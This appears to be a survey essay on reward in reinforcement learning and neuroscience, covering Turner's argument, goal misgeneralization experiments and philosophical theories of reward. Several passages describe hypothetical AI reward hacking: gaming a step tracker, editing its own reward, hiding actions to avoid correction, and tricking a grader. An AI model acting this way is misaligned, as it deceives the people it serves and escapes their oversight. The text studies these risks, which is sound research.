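Even if a reward function expresses a designer's goal exactly, a system that learns from it may pursue something else. From 2021 on, researchers argued about how closely a trained system's aim follows its reward. The argument began with the claim that the pursuit of reward could account for intelligence as a whole.

### Intelligence from a single reward

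*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that intelligence, in animals and machines, serves to maximise reward. Sutton co-wrote the paper, but its claim differs from his reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express. The newer claim is about the abilities an agent needs to pursue even one such goal in a complicated world.

Suppose a squirrel is rewarded for minimising hunger. It needs perception to recognise good nuts, motor skill to handle them in wind and snow, planning to decide where to bury them, memory to find them again, and social skill to mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Almost any reward may call for such a range of abilities. An agent that got 1 point for every round pebble it collected could collect more by learning about tides, persuading people to help and eventually founding a pebble-collecting company.

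"Reward is enough" (2021) uses AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, as its leading example. AlphaZero's reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. Researchers had earlier treated Go openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned them all together from the results of its games, and discovered new openings.

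Part of the argument is true almost by definition, since any agent that earns high reward must have the abilities that high reward requires. It is less clear that ordinary environments demand every kind of intelligence, or that an agent could acquire them all by trial and error in a reasonable time. Silver and colleagues conjecture that it could, but give no guarantee about how much experience it would need. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the thesis was too vague to mean much and that Silver and colleagues kept asserting it without specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traced the thesis to *Homo economicus*, the rational self-interested person of economic theory, and to radical behaviourism, Skinner's psychology. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with behaviourism and replied that reinforcement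 learning allows an agent to build and use an internal state.

The paper proposes that we can understand intelligence as maximising reward. That could be true of any animal that behaves as if it were maximising reward, so the squirrel does not have to want reward.

### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accepted reward maximisation but denied that a single number could be enough. They preferred vector rewards, which have one number for each objective, partly because some good compromises never score highest under any weighted sum of the objectives.

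Suppose a kitchen robot has three routines. One scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quietness, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 on both. An owner who wants the weaker score to be as high as possible will choose the balanced routine. But if the designer ranks routines by a weighted sum of the two scores, with any weights that add up to 1, the balanced routine gets 4 and the better of the other two gets at least 5.

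A robot with separate scores can also adapt faster. If the owner stops caring about noise, the robot can reuse what it has learned about cleanliness, whereas a robot that has seen only the sum has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues find several objectives in animals too. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. Even its appetite for salt depends on separate signals from the tongue, from digestion and from the concentration of the blood.

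Vamplew and colleagues concede that maximising a single number could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language. They doubt that it could produce human conversation, in which someone may want to persuade a listener today without losing that listener's trust. This example is weaker than it looks, because a pebble collector that depended on human helpers would also have to keep their trust, or it would get fewer pebbles later. Weighted sums limit which goals a reward can express, but *Reward is enough* needs only one expressible goal that requires a given ability. Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about what people should build. They argue that even if maximising one number did produce general intelligence, it would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

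### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose steering such agents with "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action did. They object to training on human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because the agent can't then discover a good strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Under their proposal, an assistant that suggests cake recipes would learn from people who had eaten the cake, not from an expert who had only read the recipe. As an example of learning from experience, they cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

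A person can't steer a general assistant with one fixed measurement, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network choose and combine measurements to suit the user's request. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or be an exam result if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction adjusts the network over time. The agent maximises the measurements while the system as a whole maximises satisfaction, much as Sorg separated the reward that guides an agent from the designer's score. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct many bad rewards before they do serious harm, though they don't promise perfect alignment.

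Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learners that plan, agreed that powerful AI would probably take this form but thought the proposal would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he pointed out that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise endlessly.

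He also describes a failure that a perfect reward function would not prevent. An agent that plans usually judges its plans with a learned value function, since the reward arrives only after it has acted. The value function is an estimate and can be wrong about kinds of plans the agent has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would be highly rewarding, but the person's learned values lead them to avoid it, so the reward never changes those values. Some people with addictions take medicines that make alcohol or opioids less rewarding. People usually approve of this, but a programmer might be alarmed if an AI system edited its own reward function for a similar reason.

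User feedback could deal with the paint shaker, since the user would complain and the reward would change. Byrnes accepts that this can fix today's agents, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. He bases this on reasoning about planning agents, not on an experiment with the kind of system that Silver and Sutton describe. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that badly specified rewards will become a serious problem again because programmers write reward functions in code and not in natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward network would take the user's messages as input, so that contrast is less clear for their proposal.

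A trained system could pursue its reward too literally, like the agent with the paint shaker, or turn reward down, like the person who refuses the drug, depending on what training does to it.

### Turner's three claims

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained systems are unlikely to pursue reward for its own sake. His essay makes three claims that people often treat as one.

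By definition, reward is an input to a learning rule that changes the system. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal, but it doesn't follow that the trained system is trying to maximise anything. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations.

Turner also thinks it is usually a mistake in practice to treat a reward function as a statement of how good different outcomes are. He would choose rewards for the behaviour they produce, as a trainer does. Sorg's fishing experiment supports him, since the best reward for some agents penalised what the designer valued most. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because a designer can write a reward function that records a preference and also use it to train a system. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues gives the exact conditions under which a reward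 function can record a preference.

Turner also predicts that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not come to value the reward signal above all else. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. His prediction is about behaviour, so it could be false even if he is right about definitions.

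### What the learning rule does with the number

Turner's point about definitions is easiest to see in REINFORCE, the simplest of a family of methods called policy gradients. A neural network receives an observation s and gives each action a a probability π(a | s). The training program draws an action at random with those probabilities, records the return G and adjusts the network's weights θ:

θ ← θ + η G ∇ log π(a | s)

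The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The return sets how far to move them, and a negative return reverses the direction. As before, η is the learning rate.

Suppose there are two actions, X and Y, and a network with one weight, which chooses X with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient is then 1 − p after X and −p after Y. If X earns r_X and Y earns r_Y, the average change to the weight is

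p · η r_X (1 − p) + (1 − p) · η r_Y (−p) = η p(1 − p)(r_X − r_Y)

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Here are two pairs of rewards, with p = 0.5 and η = 1.

| | X earns 1, Y earns 0 | X earns 0, Y earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the weight after X | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change to the weight after Y | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average change | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On average, training changes both networks in the same way, even though it would be natural to describe one as seeking a treat and the other as avoiding a punishment. At p = 0.9, the treats produce frequent changes of 0.1 and the punishments produce rare changes of 0.9, but both average 0.09. Large, rare changes make learning noisier, so developers usually subtract an estimate of the expected return from each reward. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the first pair gives the second pair.

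In this example, the training program multiplies the gradient by the return, while the network receives only the observation. To pursue reward, such a network would have to work out from its observations what reward is and how to get it. The example doesn't refute the reading of reward as an objective, because both pairs of rewards set the same task, choosing X.

In November 2022, Turner corrected his earlier claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The claim is not true of policy gradients in general. When an action is rewarded, the gradient changes the weights in whatever way makes that action more likely, which does not necessarily strengthen the computations that produced it.

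### Why a system might learn to want something else

Turner begins his case for his prediction with a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the steps that got the rubbish there, such as recognising and grasping it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that pressing the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to then aim to press the button, since training has strengthened the steps for handling rubbish and not plans involving the button.

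The obvious objection is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the robot works in a room with blue walls, blue walls accompany every reward, but nobody expects the robot to pursue them. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about food, friends and love than about how many descendants they have.

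The proofs that methods such as Q-learning find the best policy assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, so they don't settle the matter either. A robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner adds that a robot that wanted rubbish in bins would have a reason not to press the button, because it could foresee that doing so would change what it wanted.

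People don't fit this argument neatly. Turner grants that some people care strongly about pleasure for its own sake and that many care about it a little. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He also expects artificial systems to have some secondary interest in reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

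*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment in which an agent ignored a coin that the researchers had moved. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past monsters and pits. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. The computer-generated levels varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent saw only the screen and learned by a policy-gradient method that also trains a "critic", a network that estimates future return.

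When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran on to the end of the level because it had learned to go right.

They calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent find them anywhere.

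The critic had learned something different from what the agent had learned. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent kept running right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A designer who looked only at the critic would therefore have been wrong about what the agent would do.

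In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected. The agent behaved as if the keys were an end rather than a means. The learned rewards that Marklund and colleagues studied contained the same error, but the reward in this game did not.

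In a third test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from something else about the network or the learning rule. The algorithm can also make a difference. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with a different learning method came to pursue the coin after practising on levels where the coin had been moved, although it received no reward information there.

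Whether "go right" counts as a goal depends on the definition. Langosco and colleagues call behaviour goal-directed if assuming that the system is pursuing some goal predicts its path better than assuming that it is following fixed habits. When they tested this definition on example paths in a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness for a path that led to the goal's old location, and 7% for one that got stuck when the starting point moved. The calculation is impractical for large systems, and it does not show how a network represents a goal, if it does.

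These experiments fit Turner's argument that training favours anything that accompanies reward. A CoinRun agent that sought reward would have taken the coin, which still gave a reward of 10. But the experiments are a weaker test of his prediction about advanced systems, because these small networks had no information about whether they were in training or how they were scored.

### How training could produce a reward-seeker

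Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, made the strongest reply in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the first policy over time. The two policies get the same reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which it rarely does.

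For example, suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of completed tasks. A system that does the task earns 0.95 on average, and one that works out what the grader will accept earns 1. If these are the two actions in the formula above, the average push towards the second is 0.05 × p(1 − p), where p is how often the system already takes it. At p = 0.5 the push is 0.0125, at p = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller, and at p = 0 it is zero. Christiano is right that the push exists, but how much it matters depends on whether the system ever starts to think about the grader.

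Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that a system might come to want the completed task early on, while task and reward still coincided, and later avoid situations that would change what it wanted. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible if reward and task differ slightly all the time, since the system could then almost always get slightly more reward by taking the reward into account. One comment, which Turner endorsed, describes a system that has learned to be honest and notices that it could win approval by tricking a person. The system also sees that succeeding would make it more inclined to trick people, so it avoids such actions. Daniel Filan doubted this story because training in a complicated environment also strengthens the habit of trying new things.

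Wei Dai asked what would happen if the system could see its reward. A curious system might notice that its actions affect a number among its inputs and consider whether to increase it. Dai thought that training would then favour a version of the system that did increase it. Quintin Pope objected that a policy gradient can't reinforce an action the system never tries.

A simple case shows that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and they occasionally swap. A network without memory or inputs learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after a swap, until further training changes its weights. A network trained with the same policy-gradient rule, but with a memory and its past rewards as input, can learn to switch levers after a few failures. It will do so even when its weights no longer change. Its behaviour now follows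 the reward it receives, so if someone fed it false readings of 1 for the wrong lever, it would stay with that lever.

The writer Gwern Branwen uses this example to argue that Turner's case covers only a narrow class of agents. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay is about "model-free" policy gradients, which adjust behaviour without planning ahead. Gwern replies that even these methods can train a network that plans for reward, just as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced people who do. He also counts language models as planners, because they learn to imitate the writing of people who plan. His argument makes it harder to infer a system's aim from the learning rule that trained it. But it doesn't show that a given system will seek reward, since the same rule can also produce an agent that only runs to the right.

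Critics also pointed out that researchers keep the methods that earn high reward and discard the rest. Over many years, this could favour systems that maximise reward, even if a single training run would not produce one. Turner's answer about blue walls also applies here, but less well, because researchers test their methods on many different tasks, and few things other than reward accompany success on all of them.

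### Did anyone believe it?

Several commenters thought Turner was attacking a view that experts didn't hold. Richard Ngo distinguished the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces, and predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked about each. Filan defended the sentences Turner had quoted from textbooks and surveys, because the algorithm's job is to find a policy that earns high reward. Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger said their 2019 paper on learned optimisation had already said that a trained system might not pursue its reward.

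Others thought the mistake was common. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he often had to explain the point, and that people who accepted it didn't always apply it in the rest of their reasoning. Turner later described a workshop where Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to him to say trained policies will maximise reward by default, and disagreed when Turner challenged him. But Turner softened his criticism of *Reward is enough* after rereading it and deciding he had misunderstood part of it.

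### Where reward is the target by construction

Specifying the kind of algorithm resolves much of the disagreement. In some systems, the code that chooses an action explicitly searches for actions with high reward, so reward is the target by construction. In others, only the training program uses reward.

| Kind of system | How it chooses an action | Is reward the target by construction? |
|---|---|---|
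| Policy gradient, with or without a critic | A trained network gives each action a probability | No |
| Policy gradient with past rewards as input | The same, but the network can respond to reward | No, though training may make it so |
| Q-learning | It takes the action with the highest learned estimate of return | Only as estimated in training |
| Planner with a known reward function and an accurate model | It calculates which plan earns the most | Yes |
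| Planner with a learned model or value function, such as AlphaZero | It searches ahead and judges plans by predicted reward and value | Yes, but only as predicted |
| Best-of-n sampling from a language model | A program generates n replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest | Yes, for the reward model's score |

AIXI is a planner, and Turner accepts it as an exception. Unlike AIXI, a planner that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to seize the reward device. AlphaZero's search uses the actual result when it reaches the end of a game and the network's estimates otherwise. The more a planner relies on such estimates, the more vulnerable it is to the failure in Byrnes's drug example and to errors like those of the CoinRun critic.

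A language model trained with policy gradients belongs in the first row, so nothing in its construction makes reward its target. But unlike the CoinRun agent, it has been trained on a great deal of text about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore start out with some tendency to reason about its grader, and the arithmetic of the 5% grader shows that such a tendency matters a great deal. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case, and he has since reassessed his prediction as researchers began to test it on language models.

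## What reward refers to in minds and in models of them, 2019 to 2026

Reading a program's code can show whether it chooses its actions by their reward, but animals have no code to read. Psychologists still fit reinforcement learning models to animals and people. Every such model contains a reward function that the modeller chose, and it is unclear what that function stands for in the animal.

### Where an animal's reward could come from

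In Go, formal scoring rules give every game a definite result, as *The reward problem* (2024) notes, so a program's reward can simply be that result. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature scores outcomes for an animal. An animal can see and taste an apple, but it has no obvious sense organ for reward, so it has to work out for itself how good the apple is. They call this the reward paradox.

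One answer is that evolution determined the reward function. Brain circuits for needs such as hunger and fatigue send signals to dopamine neurons, which some researchers have called a "reward retina". Juechems and Summerfield accept that these circuits exist but doubt that they fully explain reward. The same hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, to someone nervous before an exam and to a committed vegetarian. A modeller can treat an empty stomach as part of the animal's environment, but a moral conviction is harder to treat that way.

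The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects to the reinforcement learning formalism because it models reward as part of the environment. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, an essay that shares his view, starts from the textbook diagram of the learning loop. An obvious fix is for the environment to return only observations, and for the agent to have a function that computes reward from those observations and its own condition. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues had already defined reward in much this way in 2021. According to *We need a field of reward function design*, the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" for brains partly because it suggests that reward is something in the environment.

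Sutton and Barto's textbook, however, already counts a reward computation inside the agent's own body as part of the environment, so "environment" there doesn't mean the outside world. Moving the reward function across the boundary between agent and environment leaves the equations unchanged, but it does make it obvious that someone still has to specify the function. Engineers often include a reward for surprise to make an agent curious. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that surprise doesn't explain human curiosity, and Juechems and Summerfield observe that such terms usually supplement an external reward rather than replace it.

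### Reward as progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield's own answer is that reward comes from the animal's goals. They start from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who defined reward as an outcome's approximate ability to restore the body's internal balance. The body has a setpoint for each need, such as a normal level of water. If δ is the distance between the animal's present state and its setpoints, the reward for a step is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

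R = δ(before) − δ(after)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 2 units short of food, and distance is measured in a straight line. Then δ is √(4² + 2²) = 4.47. A unit of water reduces it to 3.61, for a reward of 0.87, while a unit of food would give only 0.35. After three units of water, the animal is 1 unit short of water and 2 short of food. Another unit of water would now give 0.24, almost three quarters less than the first, while a unit of food would give 0.82.

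For an animal that lacks only water, the reward equals the amount it drinks, up to the setpoint. This is why ordinary models, which treat each drop of juice as a fixed reward, work well in the laboratory. Researchers usually end a session when the monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work, which is when the two accounts would begin to differ.

The formula also has the form of a potential-based bonus, with −δ as the potential and no discounting, so the rewards along any path add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. An animal can't gain reward overall by making itself thirsty and then drinking, because it loses as much reward in getting thirsty as it regains by drinking.

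Juechems and Summerfield extend this model from bodily needs to "cognitive setpoints", such as financial security or a career. A student choosing a career by reward alone would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. On their account, she first adopts a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then takes steps that bring her closer to it, such as studying for her exams. The model would also explain why some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a fixed sum, even when customers are plentiful.

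Some of their evidence for setpoints comes from brain imaging. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between gambles. They could earn the most by picking the better gamble each time, regardless of their running total, which the researchers never displayed. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, still tracked the total. In another experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to even up the numbers, and activity in a nearby region tracked how far each choice did so. The behaviour alone is weak evidence for setpoints, since under that payment rule anyone who just wanted money would have done the same.

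*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* reports four studies in which people had to choose either the best or the worst item in a set. Choosing the worst item separates doing the task well from getting something good. The speed of people's decisions depended on how well the options fitted the task, not on how rewarding they were. Activity in the brain's value network tracked the chosen item's relative fit with the task, not its relative reward, but it also tracked how rewarding the whole set was.

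A change in what people attend to can alter how they value an outcome. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, discuss an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which people learned about several options. Some were occasionally asked how they felt about an option, and others how much reward they expected from it. Those asked about the amount of reward later relied less on comparisons with the alternatives they had seen beside each option. Molinaro and Collins suggest that the question drew attention to the amounts themselves.

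The theory is weakest at explaining where setpoints come from. Evolution can supply one for water but not for becoming a lawyer. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains goals by the reward they are expected to bring. Juechems and Summerfield recognize that this explanation would be circular in their theory, because they define reward by distance to a goal. They suggest that people may build complex goals as means to simpler ones, or pick them up from friends and advertising, but admit that they don't know how this happens. They also concede that people do some things simply because they like them, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

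### Minds that rank what they meet

In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2023) assumes that minds assign reward to what they sense, but leaves open where the reward comes from. She argues that the purpose of assigning reward is to select what the mind looks at, remembers and does. She calls this process valuation. It is automatic and depends on a person's goals and situation, so coffee is rewarding to someone who wants a productive morning but not to someone who wants to sleep.

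Haas's most striking example is binocular rivalry, in which a viewer shown a different image in each eye sees the two images alternately. People tend to see an image first or for longer if it has come with a reward, and tend to see the other image if it has come with a punishment. If reward and punishment only made an image more informative, both should have favoured the image they came with. She concludes that valuation helps to determine what people see, as well as what they do about it.

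She also draws on evidence from Parkinson's disease. People are better at remembering to carry out a task later if they will be paid for it. Parkinson's damages the brain's reward system, and most studies find that patients are worse at remembering to do things later. This fits her account, but the disease has many other effects that could contribute.

Haas defends only the claim that valuation is widespread in the mind, alongside other kinds of thinking. She rejects the stronger claim that it guides all mental selection, since a single counterexample would refute it and an evolved mind probably contains some. Her account explains why a model built for choices between rewards should also be useful for attention and memory. She says little about why a particular thing is rewarding. If the reward of a coffee depends on wanting a productive morning, for example, she doesn't explain where that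 want comes from.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, adds that some of a mind's values lie in how it divides up possibilities, rather than in reward or expected reward. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist and disavowed its rules, including the separation of dairy from meat. If Masha still sorts every meal into dairy and meat, a modeller who looked only for rewards attached to the two categories could find none and miss the influence her upbringing still has.

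### Reward signals as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that the puzzle arises because people want whatever plays the role of reward in a mind to meet two demands. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal, since it has to drive learning from birth, and it should be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

Innate signals, such as those from food or injury, meet the first demand. But if they are also the target, then science and love are only means to more of those signals, and the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces them. Acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children, are more plausible targets, but people presumably learn such goals, and on this theory learning already requires a target. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this difficulty.

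De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind tries to maximise a quantity he calls basic value, which it never observes directly, and that reward signals are only evidence about that quantity. He compares this to seeing. Light on the retina leads the brain to represent an object as three metres away, but the representation is about the distance, not the retina. In the same way, a sweet taste changes how valuable food seems because the mind treats the taste as evidence of the food's basic value.

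To make this precise, he changes the Markov decision process. The reward function disappears, and a hidden parameter θ takes its place. θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each step. The agent doesn't know the true parameter, θ\*, but after each step it receives an observation o, such as a taste, with probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ). An ideal agent uses Bayes' rule to keep a probability b(θ) for each possible parameter, and estimates the value of a state by averaging over them:

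V(s) = Σ b(θ) V_θ(s)

An agent that isn't ideal can use the ordinary temporal-difference rule, with the observation o in place of the reward r. If the problem is small enough to list every state in a table, the estimates still approach the true values as long as the signal is right on average, meaning that the expected o for each step equals u_θ\*(s, a, s′). For example, if a bowl of soup has a basic value of 1 and its taste gives a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the estimate for the soup settles at 1 with a suitably shrinking learning rate. De Font-Reaulx also gives a case in which learning fails because basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal follows sugar. The estimates then come to rank foods by sugar, and eating more meals doesn't correct them.

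The model resembles the corrupted reward channel of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, which de Font-Reaulx cites. In both, the agent needs a second source of evidence to detect a misleading signal. In a person, that source could be reasoning. His example is someone who wants a doughnut, then wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though no new taste has corrected the estimate.

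The doughnut example and the rats that rushed to a lever for salt they had never liked both count against any theory in which wants change only through new reward signals. But the doughnut example doesn't favour evidentialism over every rival. A planner with a fixed reward function that penalised poor health would also want the doughnut less after reading the label, because the label would change the planner's predictions. The two theories differ over whether the person already had a fixed penalty for poor health or was still learning how much health mattered.

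Evidentialism gives an agent a direct reason not to press the button, because a signal the agent produces itself carries no information about basic value. Similarly, an optical illusion stops being evidence about length once the viewer knows the trick. De Font-Reaulx suggests that a rational AI system of this kind would therefore not tamper with its reward. This depends on the system recognising where the signal came from. The sandwich drone also treated signals as evidence, but it misled itself by believing its own messages.

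To the objection that a model without a reward function is no longer reinforcement learning, he replies that the standard model is a special case, in which the reward signal both trains the system and serves as its target. Another objection is that the theory requires objective values for the mind to estimate. He denies this and defines basic value by its effect in the mind, where more of it produces proportionally stronger motivation. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness and whose actions can all be explained without supposing that anything in the world is holy.

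The second reply raises a problem. The convergence result is that estimates approach the values fixed by θ\*, which requires a true θ\*. If nothing is holy, it is hard to say what Kurt's feelings of holiness could be right about on average. De Font-Reaulx treats what would make such estimates accurate as a further question, but his account of learning depends on the answer.

### Whether learning can change the target

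The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada spoke the next day at the same meeting, UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he argued that an agent can't learn its reward function in any meaningful sense, because that function is the standard for what counts as an improvement in learning. An agent rewarded for cheese but not for grapes may pick grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it will pick the cheese if it knows what it is doing and makes no mistakes. Adding a process that selects among reward functions doesn't help, because that process needs a fixed standard of its own. Sripada concluded that such agents aren't truly responsible for acting on a bad reward function, and that people aren't either if they are built this way.

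Sripada's account allows for acquired tastes. A fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, wasn't born wanting them to win. He suggests that the team becomes a source of reward through a fixed, innate basis for attachment, such as the company of a father and friends.

Sripada argues that enough experience wouldn't lead an agent with bad aims to good ones in the way that enough evidence leads people with different initial beliefs to the same conclusion. Experience does change an agent's estimates of value, which correspond to beliefs. But the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and evidence doesn't change that rule.

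This is compatible with evidentialism, though it sounds like a rejection of it. De Font-Reaulx's agent revises its beliefs about a fixed θ\*, so it can discover what it was after all along but can't decide to be after something else. Taha reports that Sutton and Haas similarly described motivation as involuntary in their discussion. Someone who enjoys pizza, for example, can't simply decide to dislike it.

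### Goods without a common scale

All these theories reduce reward to a single number. Juechems and Summerfield keep hunger and thirst on separate scales, but their distance formula combines them into one reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan question whether goals can always be combined this way. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better, nor are they equally good. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass.

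Incomparable goods are the more serious problem. Bowling and colleagues showed that a Markov reward can express a goal only if the goal satisfies the completeness axiom, which incomparable goods violate. The lack of a common unit matters less than the paper suggests. Someone who always knows whether they would rather walk or eat has a complete ranking of the two, even if they can't say how much walking equals a given amount of eating. Utility theory derives its numbers from such choices, so the goods don't need to share a unit beforehand.

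Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want people who write a reward function to know which goals they are ruling out, and to consider other ways of describing goals, including constraints and logical formulas. They count preferences as another way of describing goals, which may have its own limits. They don't ask researchers to give up reward, and they say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since Sutton offered it as a way to organise thinking about goals.

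### Combining goals and combining behaviours

Abel and Ho develop the idea of a language for goals. The preference that a set of rewards expresses depends partly on the rule for combining them. For example, the reward sequences 2, −1, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 6 add up to 5 and 6, so the second is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same sequences come to 2 and 0.75, so the first is better.

A notation for goals is useful because it lets one combine goals before planning. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat and three pieces of cheese. In one situation, the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one. In another, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the big cheese lies straight ahead, the blue one to the left and the pink one to the right. The best route bends left for the first goal and right for the second. The average of the two routes runs straight ahead and misses both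 small cheeses. If the rat instead combines the goals and then plans, it fetches all three.

So a goal can't just be a summary of the behaviour it produces. If two rats had learned the two routes as fixed habits, no blend of their habits would contain the route that collects everything. With reward functions, adding the two usually gives the right result, since the sum gives reward for each cheese. But maximising the sum isn't quite the same as wanting all three, because a rat that maximised it would skip the pink cheese if it were far enough away.

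Different notations can also express nearly the same goal but differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to similar behaviour, but the second is easier to plan with because one can start by thinking of a dish. Juechems and Summerfield's student may likewise find it easier to plan with "become a lawyer" than with "have the most rewarding life".

### Can an agent be mistaken about its own reward?

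An agent can be wrong about value, because value is a prediction. Whether it can be wrong about reward depends on what reward refers to, as two cases illustrate. A hungry rat will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which doesn't nourish it. For the second case, suppose that Juechems and Summerfield's student becomes a lawyer and finds that she doesn't like being one.

| What reward is | The rat drinking saccharin | The disappointed lawyer |
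|---|---|---|
| The signal itself | It gets real reward and makes no mistake | She predicted her rewards wrongly |
| Progress towards a goal (Juechems and Summerfield) | It misjudges its own state | She reached her goal, perhaps at the expense of others |
| Evidence about basic value (de Font-Reaulx) | It receives misleading evidence | She learns that the law has less basic value than she thought |
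| Notation for a preference (Abel and Ho) | It is mistaken only if it prefers nourishment to sweetness | She may have misdescribed what she preferred |

Juechems and Summerfield allow that people can be wrong about their present state, because they can be unsure whether they are hungry, tired or happy. They say less about mistaken setpoints. They describe balance among all of a person's goals as a kind of wellbeing, so a career could be a bad goal because it frustrates the others. But if the lawyer's career frustrates none of her other goals, nothing in the theory makes it the wrong goal.

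According to Haas, valuation happens without the person's awareness, so people can have false beliefs about what their own minds find rewarding. But the assignment of reward isn't itself a belief, and she gives no standard that would make it correct or incorrect. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some goods, such as happiness and justice, may be incomparable. If two goods are incomparable, an agent that can't say which it prefers isn't ignorant of anything, although a modeller who fitted a reward to its choices would still get a number for each.

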